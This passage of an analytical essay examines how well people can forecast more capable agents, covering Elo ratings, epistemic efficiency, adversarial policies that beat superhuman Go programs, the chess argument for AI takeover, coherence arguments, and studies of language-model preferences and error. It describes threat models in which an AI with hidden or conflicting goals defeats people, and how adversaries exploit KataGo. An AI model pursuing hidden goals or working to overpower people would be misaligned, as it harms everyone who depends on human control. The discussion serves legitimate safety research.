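where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, $A$ has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-1}) \approx 0.91$. With a lead of 800 points it is $1/(1 + 10^{-2}) \approx 0.99$. No knowledge of chess goes into the calculation beyond who beat whom.

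In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives Elo ratings of 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and about 3549 for the program Stockfish 14. The Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.02 per game against Stockfish, or about two points from a hundred games. The formula's estimates are crude when the rating gap is very large. titotal calculates their own chance of beating Carlsen as 1 in 24,000, but adds that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

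Now suppose that a forecaster tries to predict the stronger player's moves instead, and gets each one right 60% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row is

$$0.6^{40} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about once in a billion tries. With an 800-point gap, the same forecaster can name the likely winner before the game starts and will seldom be wrong.

The 60% figure is an assumption, and probably a generous one for an amateur. Yosha Chess' *Oracle*, an article about a program that imitates human players, reports that the players in a set of amateur games chose Stockfish's preferred move only 39% of the time. An amateur who predicted Stockfish by asking "what would I play here?" might do about that well. Amateurs aren't easy to predict either. Maia, a program built to predict their moves, got about 52% of them right.

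A match rate also doesn't account for how hard the positions were. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating in chess, argues in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* that matching a computer's move means much less when one move is clearly best than when many are nearly equal. In a game full of forced replies, even a weak player could predict a long run of moves, so the true odds of matching vary a great deal from game to game.

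### Efficiency and market prices

When a much stronger player makes a move that looks bad to you, you should usually doubt your own analysis. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* turns this attitude into a definition. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it makes no real errors there that the observer can systematically predict, though it may still make other errors.

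An agent is epistemically efficient if people can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence probably couldn't calculate the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you expect its estimate to be 10% too high, you must have a reason, and it could use the same reason to correct the estimate. This requires the agent to be able to learn any model of the world that people can learn, or people would sometimes know better.

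An instrumentally efficient agent always chooses a strategy that does at least as well, by its own standards, as the best one the observer can think of, so the observer can rule some actions out. Suppose someone says that a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, will pursue strategy X, and you can think of a strategy Y that seems to produce more paperclips. You can predict that it won't choose X, unless Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. It won't necessarily choose Y, because it may have found something better than both.

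Arbital compares such an agent to share prices in busy markets. Anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% monthly changes in the share prices of America's largest companies is almost certainly wrong. The prices may be wrong, but people can't tell in which direction. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he loves Super Mario. The people selling him the shares have heard of Super Mario too. If they hadn't, the first fund to find out would have bought the shares and pushed the price up.

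This explanation of why markets are hard to beat doesn't carry over to a single AI system. A market price gets corrected because anyone who notices an error can make money by trading on it. Arbital gives the example of a company with a bad chief executive, where outsiders may know about the mistake for years but can't profit by fixing it, so it persists. An AI's errors are more like a company's decisions than its share price, so if the AI is efficient, it must be because it finds its own errors.

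One reader of Arbital's article offered a proof that a superintelligence would make no errors that people could predict. It would correct any bias it knew about, and it is by definition better than people at predicting its own errors, so it would already have corrected any error that people could predict. But being better than people at predicting errors does not mean predicting every error that they can. A system might find a thousand mistakes that people would miss and still overlook one that is obvious to them.

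Efficiency also requires more than a slight advantage in ability. A slightly stronger chess player will usually beat you, but you will sometimes correctly spot their blunders. According to Arbital, an ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as efficient, but the article doesn't claim that a grandmaster with hours to study the position should do so. Another reader objected that few arguments about dangerous AI depend on efficiency, since a system could be dangerous while being smarter than people in only some ways. The reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the argument needs.

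### What the outcome forecast depends on

A forecast that a more capable agent will get what it wants can fail if the forecaster is wrong about what the agent wants. Kasparov is clearly trying to win in a championship match, but a grandmaster playing a child may be trying to lose convincingly. The goals of future AI systems may be much harder to know.

The agent must also be better across the whole domain in which the contest takes place. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. The author would bet their life savings that it could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single game. That seems a good bet if both sides can only play chess, but AlphaZero's skill at chess would not help if the grandmasters were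 allowed to unplug the computer.

Even an agent that has a known goal and plays far better than its opponent may have a weakness the opponent can exploit. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones.

### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. This search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

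The researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary played that version repeatedly and learned only from its own side of the games. While planning its moves, it could give KataGo's network any position and get the network's response. It had no access to the network's internal numbers, and during games it could only place stones or pass.

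The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary left stones scattered in areas that KataGo evaluated as its own. KataGo then passed, as a human might when the game is clearly decided, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the scattered stones prevented it from scoring those areas, so it lost.

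When the researchers blocked this trick and trained again, the new adversary used a different one. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, apparently because KataGo misjudges how safe a ring is. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

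The adversaries are bad at Go and lose to amateurs, but they beat KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. A forecaster who estimated an adversary's rating from its games against amateurs would have been nearly certain that KataGo would win, and would have been wrong almost every time.

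Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three defences could fix the problem. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions that contained the trap. The resulting program stopped losing to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat it. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The ring attack also beat that program, which suggests that the original network design wasn't the cause.

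| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Type of attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | ring | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | ring | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on trap positions | 512 | gift of two stones | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on trap positions | 4,096 | ring | 65% |
| May 2024, further training on trap positions | 65,536 | ring | 56% |
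| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | ring, from the ninth-round adversary | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The defences stopped the attacks that KataGo had trained against and made new attacks less reliable when KataGo searched deeply. But even the lowest win rate in the table is remarkably high for an attacker that loses to amateurs. The variations of the ring attack that defeated KataGo also look subtle to people and make little difference to how hard the trap is for a person to avoid.

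An expert who knows the ring trick can predict a specific mistake that KataGo will make, so KataGo isn't efficient relative to that expert, although it would beat them easily in a normal game. A presentation published by the Future of Life Institute compared people who think they can spot the mistakes of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top Go professional, to people who think they can see exploitable patterns in share prices. That was reasonable advice for someone watching an ordinary game, but it would be surprising if the AlphaGo family were immune to this kind of attack, because KataGo's training method is modelled on that of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that another team attacked a replica of AlphaZero in a similar way and won 65% of games when the replica searched 800 positions per move.

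The attacks are weaker evidence that people could beat a superintelligence by finding its blind spots, because the adversaries needed a huge number of practice games against a KataGo that never changed. People facing a hostile system might get only one attempt, and the system might learn from its losses. But a developer who has a copy of the system could train adversaries against it before releasing it. The Go results show that being much better than people on average doesn't guarantee being better in every situation, even in a game where an opponent is always trying to find weaknesses.

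### The chess argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, it will probably have goals that conflict with human survival, and people will lose. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish. A person can't predict which moves will defeat them, because that would require playing as well as Stockfish, but this is no reason to expect to win. The book's supplement adds that a child in a film might beat Magnus Carlsen by making "illogical" moves that catch him off guard, but in a real game the child would lose.

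The chess comparison requires an account of what the AI is trying to do. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Stockfish as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits openings. They use "wanting" to describe behaviour, and they think that training a system to succeed also trains it to want. But Stockfish can only win if its opponent loses, whereas an AI could achieve its goal in the real world without harming anyone. The forecast that people will lose therefore needs a further argument that the AI's goal conflicts with their interests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would want the resources people depend on, but chess provides no evidence for this.

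Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that superhuman AI may arrive fairly soon but argues that chess is a poor model of what would follow. Both chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals and biologists don't have these advantages and often have to find out what works by trying it, which takes time and resources however clever they are.

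Hidden information alone doesn't protect people, since programs have also beaten professionals at poker. The need for experiments is a more serious obstacle, because it would slow a superintelligence down and give people a chance to notice what it was doing. But the complexity of the world also makes forecasting harder for people. A chess player can list every move Stockfish could make next, but nobody could list everything an AI could do in the world. The objection is therefore a good reason to be less sure that the AI would win, but it doesn't make a human victory certain.

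Understanding AI also points out that chess players start with equal forces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge. The supplement partly answers this by arguing that Carlsen would probably still beat most people after giving up a rook. A stronger player can give up more material as the gap in skill grows.

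That reply shows that skill can make up for a lack of resources, but not how much skill it would take to make up for not having an army. In chess, people can measure this by playing games with pieces removed. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the real world, and Fermi was not as far ahead of Roosevelt as a superintelligence would be ahead of everyone. This is probably the weakest part of the chess argument, because its conclusion depends on how far skill can replace resources in the real world, which chess games can't establish.

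Understanding AI says a person could also get roughly even chances against a chess program by running their own copy and playing the moves it recommends. Windows on Theory, a blog about theoretical computer science, similarly says that people in a conflict with AI would use every tool they have. Understanding AI therefore argues that the important comparison is between the best AI and people advised by the second-best AI. It predicts that the first superhuman system will be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and that rival companies will catch up within months.

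If so, the gap would be much smaller than the one between a person and Stockfish, and the outcome much harder to predict. But the people would need advisers that were trying to help them. Understanding AI agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers can't train AI systems to follow human values predictably, but its argument relies on developers being able to give copies of leading models different goals and make them willing to help. Both claims could be true if rough control over an adviser's goals were enough. If rough control isn't enough, people would be taking advice from a system whose goals they had failed to predict.

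## What follows from assuming that a system is rational

Yudkowsky expects Kasparov to win because he assumes that Kasparov picks moves he believes will help him win. The most general of the proposed principles of cognition extends this assumption to everything that has goals. The principle is that an agent does what it believes will serve its goals, and it would cover a chess program, a shopper and a superintelligence. On its own it rules out very little, and most of the debate about it is over what a forecaster must add to rule out more.

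### The intentional stance and the knowledge level

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. You take the physical stance when you work out its behaviour from the laws of physics. You take the design stance when you assume it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. You take the intentional stance when you treat it as a rational agent, decide which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its play from its circuits or program, but anyone who knows chess can ask which move would be good for it.

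The computer scientist Allen Newell reached a similar idea from engineering. In *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), a presidential address that he published in full in 1982, he proposed describing computers at a level above their programs. At this level, an agent has goals, knowledge and possible actions. The one law connecting them, which Newell called the principle of rationality, is that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

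Suppose a traveller wants to catch the nine o'clock train and believes that it leaves from platform 4. The principle predicts that she will go to platform 4, even if the train really leaves from platform 7, because her goal and her belief determine what she does. Now suppose she wants a carton of milk and finds forty identical cartons on the shelf. The principle predicts that she will leave the shop with milk, but not which carton she will take. If she has time to buy milk or catch the train but not both, the principle doesn't even predict which goal she will pursue.

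Newell accepted that prediction at the knowledge level is incomplete, and that a forecaster often needs to know something about the system's program. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called a system predictable at the knowledge level if someone can use the principle of rationality to predict its behaviour. He also distinguished learning that changes what a system knows from learning that only makes it more efficient.

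Chess programs show why efficiency matters. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so an agent that knew everything the rules imply would play perfectly, but no program does. A program that runs ten times faster will usually play better, even with no new information about chess. To predict its moves, a forecaster needs to know both what it knows and what it can work out in the time it has. The idealisation should fit better as a system becomes more capable, but by Vinge's principle a better fit won't help people predict its exact moves.

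A more awkward problem is that a forecaster can always defend the principle after a failed prediction by revising what the agent is assumed to have wanted or believed. If the traveller walks to platform 7, perhaps she heard an announcement, and if she leaves the station, perhaps she no longer wanted to go. The philosopher Karl Popper called his own version of the principle nearly empty and, strictly speaking, false, though very useful. It is useful when the forecaster has independent evidence of what the agent wants and believes, but there may be very little such evidence for a future AI system.

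### The money pump

Coherence arguments are meant to avoid this problem by focusing on choices that would be a mistake whatever the agent's goals were. The standard example is a circular preference, where the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose an agent prefers a ticket to Paris over one to Berlin, Rome over Paris, and Berlin over Rome, and will pay €10 to swap its ticket for one it prefers. It starts with the Berlin ticket and €100, and a dealer offers it one swap after another.

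| Swap | Ticket held | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Berlin | €100 |
| 1 | Paris | €90 |
| 2 | Rome | €80 |
| 3 | Berlin | €70 |

After three swaps the agent has the ticket it started with and €30 less. If the dealer keeps going, the agent runs out of money on the tenth swap, holding a ticket to Paris that it could have had for €10.

No utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give Paris a higher number than Berlin, Rome a higher number than Paris and Berlin a higher number than Rome, which would make Berlin's number higher than itself. Similar arguments target other defects, including some in how an agent handles probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley puts the question behind all of them as whether advanced artificial agents will satisfy four axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four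 chooses as if it were maximising expected utility:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes the same chance of a third option into both.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

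According to the coherence argument, an agent that violates an axiom of rational choice can end up giving up resources for nothing. Capable agents will tend to avoid this, so they will look as if they maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky argues that if a person can easily spot an inconsistency in advance, a strong and general enough optimisation process should already have removed it, so people shouldn't expect to predict any such inconsistency in a system much smarter than they are. He is applying his idea of efficiency to preferences instead of chess moves, and the result is a prediction about what the system won't do.

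The money pump works only if the dealer knows the agent's preferences and offers the swaps in the right order, and the agent doesn't look ahead. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence could refuse the first swap, or notice after one round that it was back in Berlin and stop.

### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that the theorems people cite don't support the argument. A coherence theorem would state that an agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated, roughly, if another available strategy beats it whatever happens. Thornley says that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, for example, describes agents that satisfy the axioms and doesn't show what happens to agents that violate them.

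His main objection is to completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a ticket to Rome and a painting, and adding €10 to the ticket doesn't change this. If it were exactly indifferent, it would prefer the ticket with the €10. An agent that starts with the ticket and €10 might swap both for the painting, then later swap the painting for the ticket alone, which leaves it €10 worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. In this case, it would keep the painting. Its preferences are still incomplete, so no single utility function represents them, but no series of trades can leave it with something it likes less than what it gave up.

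One response is that the coherence arguments were only meant to show that an agent which avoids hurting itself in some particular way will have a matching kind of consistency. This reading is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion. A forecaster who knows that Thornley's agent is too clever to be money-pumped can predict that it won't finish with the bare ticket, but not whether it will finish with the painting or with the ticket and €10.

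### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, that even if a capable agent maximises expected utility, almost nothing follows about how it behaves. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

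The first premise has a short proof. Take any agent, write $h$ for everything that has happened so far and $a$ for an action, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so it maximises this function. The construction also works for a robot that only twitches, and for the agent with the tickets, which under such a function wanted the ten swaps it paid €100 for. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that, whatever an agent has been observed to do, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

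This function is useless for prediction. To write it down, a forecaster must already know what the agent would do in every situation.

The usual reply is to restrict what the utility function may range over. Suppose that the agent with the tickets cares only about what it ends up holding, and that it prefers more money to less. Then Berlin with €70 must be worse than Berlin with €100, and an agent that can foresee the three swaps will not make them. Rationality rules out the swaps again, but only with two added assumptions about this agent rather than about agents in general. Restricting the function to outcomes isn't enough by itself, since an agent that was indifferent between all outcomes could still do anything.

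Defenders of coherence arguments think that training supplies these assumptions. If developers reward a system for its results, going round in circles wastes time and money and earns less reward, so training should remove it. Shah doesn't deny this, and he thinks there are good reasons to expect people to build goal-directed systems. He only insists that those reasons are facts about people and training methods, which no theorem establishes. Grace (2021) argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence does at least push agents toward goal-directed behavior. Such a push is compatible with his two premises, and a forecaster can treat it as a tendency but not a guarantee.

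Shah seems right about the logic, and his opponents seem right that the restriction is often realistic. But the restriction can also exclude preferences that affect behavior. Many people won't lie even when lying would get them what they want and nobody would find out. They care about their own actions as well as results, and a utility function that covers only the final state of the world omits their preferences about actions. A forecaster who assumed that an AI cared only about results would badly mispredict its behavior if its training had given it similar scruples.

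A utility function also has content if it is much shorter than the list of choices it explains. Describing an agent's choices between pairs of 500 outcomes could take a separate entry for each of the $500 \times 499 / 2 = 124{,}750$ pairs if the agent has no consistent ranking, but takes only 500 numbers if it has one. If someone can estimate those numbers from a small share of the pairs and then predict the agent's choices on the rest, the claim that it has a utility function has passed a test it could have failed.

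### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran this kind of test on 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some were trivial, such as receiving a kayak, and others were not, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because models can favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation around it. Call the average utilities of two outcomes $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. The model then chooses the first outcome with probability

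$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The researchers found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like the one with the tickets, compared with a quarter for an agent that flipped a coin for every pair. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models.

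Larger models also came closer to expected utility. For these models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. This held even when the probabilities weren't given and the model had to estimate them, as with the result of a future election.

Some of the fitted utilities would have been hard to guess. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, although Mazeika and colleagues note that asking the model directly may produce a denial. They also found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If that trend continued, measuring the utilities of current models would help somewhat in predicting the preferences of future models.

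These results are good evidence that the models' answers have a consistent order, but much weaker evidence that the models have goals. A model that ranked outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sounded would also pass the test for circular preferences. Because the models have to choose one option, they can't call two lives equally valuable or decline to answer, so a slight, unimportant leaning can look like a considered exchange rate. Averaging over both orders of the options would also make a model that always answered "A" look perfectly indifferent, when its answers depend on the layout of the question.

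It matters more to a forecaster whether the utilities predict what a model does when nobody is offering it two options. The researchers tested this with open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, well below what you would expect from an agent that maximises its utility. The test also measured only the models' answers, not their actions. Someone who had measured all 500 utilities would know a lot about how the model answers questions of the same form, but less about what it would do if left to work alone on a computer for a week.

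### Systematic and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models get things wrong. A system that reliably pursues the wrong goal will fail in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" will fail differently each time. To separate the two, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times in most of their experiments and used a standard decomposition from statistics:

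$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

A programming task with a single automated test can be scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model passes in 21 of 30 attempts, its average score is 0.7 and its average squared error is 0.3. The squared bias is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and the variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so error-incoherence is $0.21 / 0.3 = 70\%$. If it passes in only 3 attempts, the average squared error is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 10%.

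The tasks included science, general-knowledge and safety questions, as well as real software repairs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025 and since overtaken. On tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Those tasks may simply have been harder, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each task into longer and shorter halves. The longer attempts were more erratic, although about equally accurate.

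Making a model larger had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over many steps. They conclude that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

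*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from the LessWrong community, objects that this conclusion relies on two meanings of "incoherent". By the study's definition, a system that almost never errs is still highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, though it could pursue a goal very effectively. The same definition makes a rock perfectly coherent. The critique adds that in most of the experiments larger models were as erratic as smaller ones or less so. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. A reply on behalf of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence.

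The programming example strengthens the first objection, because with a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 70% of the time therefore becomes more "incoherent" just by getting better. This problem affects the finding about longer attempts less than the finding about size, because the longer and shorter attempts had similar accuracy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues more generally that some of the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested.

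The study also could not have detected some wrong goals. It measures bias as distance from the correct answer, on tasks where the researchers say the training objective was probably close to the intended one. A system that answered exam questions correctly but pursued its own aims elsewhere would show no bias. So the results are evidence about honest mistakes on hard tasks, but provide little evidence about whether a more capable system would have a hidden goal.

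The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers and find that the averages fall into a consistent order. Hägele and colleagues study the scatter that such averaging removes and find that it accounts for a larger share of the error as tasks get longer. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still act erratically in any one long attempt to bring about its top choice.

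Random variation in a system's behavior most weakens predictions about what the system won't do. "It won't do that, because that serves none of its goals" is a good argument only about an agent that rarely acts against its goals. If a system acts against its goals once in a thousand decisions and makes a million decisions a day, it will do so about a thousand times a day, and a forecaster who knows its goals still can't tell when. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers. This works for exam questions, but they point out that it is impractical for a system acting in the world, which usually can't go back and retry a step.

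## How far past behaviour fixes future behaviour

A system that never acts at random can still be hard to predict in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much a system's past decisions reveal about what it will do elsewhere, assuming that it is rational, that it understands the setting it trained in, and that people know exactly what it is trying to maximise. Even under these assumptions, observing thousands of decisions sometimes doesn't rule out any of the actions the system could take in the new setting.

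Bellot and colleagues start from Dennett's intentional stance. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, and this description helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes. But past winters were dark as well as cold, so a bear that acted as if short days made food scarce would have behaved the same way so far, but would behave differently in a warm winter.

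### World models, grounding and predictability

Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI acts on a world model made of variables and rules. Each rule sets the value of one variable from other variables and hidden factors. To work out the effect of holding a variable at a certain value, you replace that variable's rule with the value and leave the other rules unchanged. The AI only has to act as if it contained these rules.

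An AI is *grounded* in an environment if it has correct beliefs about what each action leads to there. This is a strong assumption, but a reasonable one for a system that has learned by trying every action many times. The observer can see how often each result follows each action, but can't see the AI's world model.

The AI is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one action. To rule out an action, the observer has to find another that scores higher on every world model that fits the observations. The AI is *strongly predictable* if only one action remains. If the AI has only two options, ruling out one makes it strongly predictable.

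### The medical example

An AI tries to help as many patients as possible recover by choosing between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, and on unmeasured factors such as fitness. The unmeasured factors divide patients into five equally common hidden cases.

The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. It now has to treat patients who are taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. The table below gives two world models, A and B, that the AI might have. In the treatment columns, 1 means the patient recovers.

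| Hidden case | Normal blood pressure | Treatment 0, normal | Treatment 1, normal | Treatment 0, fixed (A) | Treatment 1, fixed (A) | Treatment 0, fixed (B) | Treatment 1, fixed (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

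The models make all the same predictions under normal conditions, so no record of past patients could distinguish them. With blood pressure fixed at 1, model A scores treatment 0 at 0.2 and treatment 1 at 0.8, while model B scores them at 0.8 and 0.4. An AI with model A therefore chooses treatment 1, and an AI with model B chooses treatment 0.

Treatment 1 may not be the better choice for patients whose blood pressure a drug has changed to 1, even though it cured every past patient with that blood pressure, while treatment 0 cured half. Those past patients were all in hidden cases 1 and 4, and their blood pressure may have been a sign of whatever made treatment 1 work for them. Changing other patients' blood pressure may not give them whatever else the treatment needs to work.

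The observer can still set limits. The second drug changes nothing for cases 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 cures both of them and treatment 0 cures only case 4. The other 60% have never had a blood pressure of 1, so either treatment might cure all of them or none. This gives the ranges

$$0.4 \le \text{treatment 1} \le 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$$

$$0.2 \le \text{treatment 0} \le 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$$

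In the worst case for treatment 1, its lead over treatment 0 is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. In the worst case for treatment 0, its lead over treatment 1 is $0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8$. The observer can rule out one treatment only if the other is ahead even in its own worst case. Neither is, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, and the AI is not even weakly predictable.

This limit differs from Vinge's principle because it doesn't depend on the AI being smarter than the observer. A superintelligent observer with records of a billion patients would have the same two ranges, since the records don't contain the missing information.

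### When the observer can rule an action out

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this calculation. In the simplest case, where the AI gets no information about the individual patient, let $q$ be the share of past cases in which the variable already had its new value. Let $s$ be the share in which it had that value and the action also succeeded. Then

$$s \le \text{score after the change} \le s + (1 - q)$$

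The observer can rule out an action if and only if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other action. Bellot and colleagues show that when no action can be ruled out this way, we can construct two world models that fit all the data but differ on which action is better.

The range is $1 - q$ wide, so prediction works best when the new setting resembles what was already common. Suppose that 90% of past patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 still cured all of them and treatment 0 half. Treatment 1 would then score at least 0.9 and treatment 0 at most 0.55, so the observer could predict treatment 1 with certainty. With these cure rates, the observer can be certain only if the share exceeds two-thirds.

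Extra information about the patient can make the AI harder to predict. Suppose the AI also reads the patient's heart rate, which the second drug might change. Say 90% of past patients had the new blood pressure, but only 5% had it together with the heart rate the AI now sees. The other 10% of patients might all end up with that heart rate too, and nobody knows how they would respond. The theorem's general formula then gives each treatment a range of width $0.10 / (0.05 + 0.10)$, or two-thirds, instead of one-tenth.

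Watching the AI in several environments helps if the AI is grounded in all of them, because the observer can use whichever environment gives the tightest limit for each action. But the paper proves that past behaviour rules out nothing if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time. The table gives the resulting worst cases in the medical example. The observer can rule out an action only if the other action's figure is above zero.

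| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1's lead, at worst | Treatment 0's lead, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and the drug fixes blood pressure at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of officially recovered patients as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The new patients are older, and 90% have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
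| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a figure of −1 means the observer knows nothing about the AI's preference. The figures for older patients come from a bound that may be too cautious, so an AI might be more predictable there than they indicate. If the AI pursues its own measure and the observer doesn't know how it relates to the official one, both figures fall to −1. An AI that notices only large differences in score is also harder to predict, because the observer can rule out an action only if another beats it by more than some minimum.

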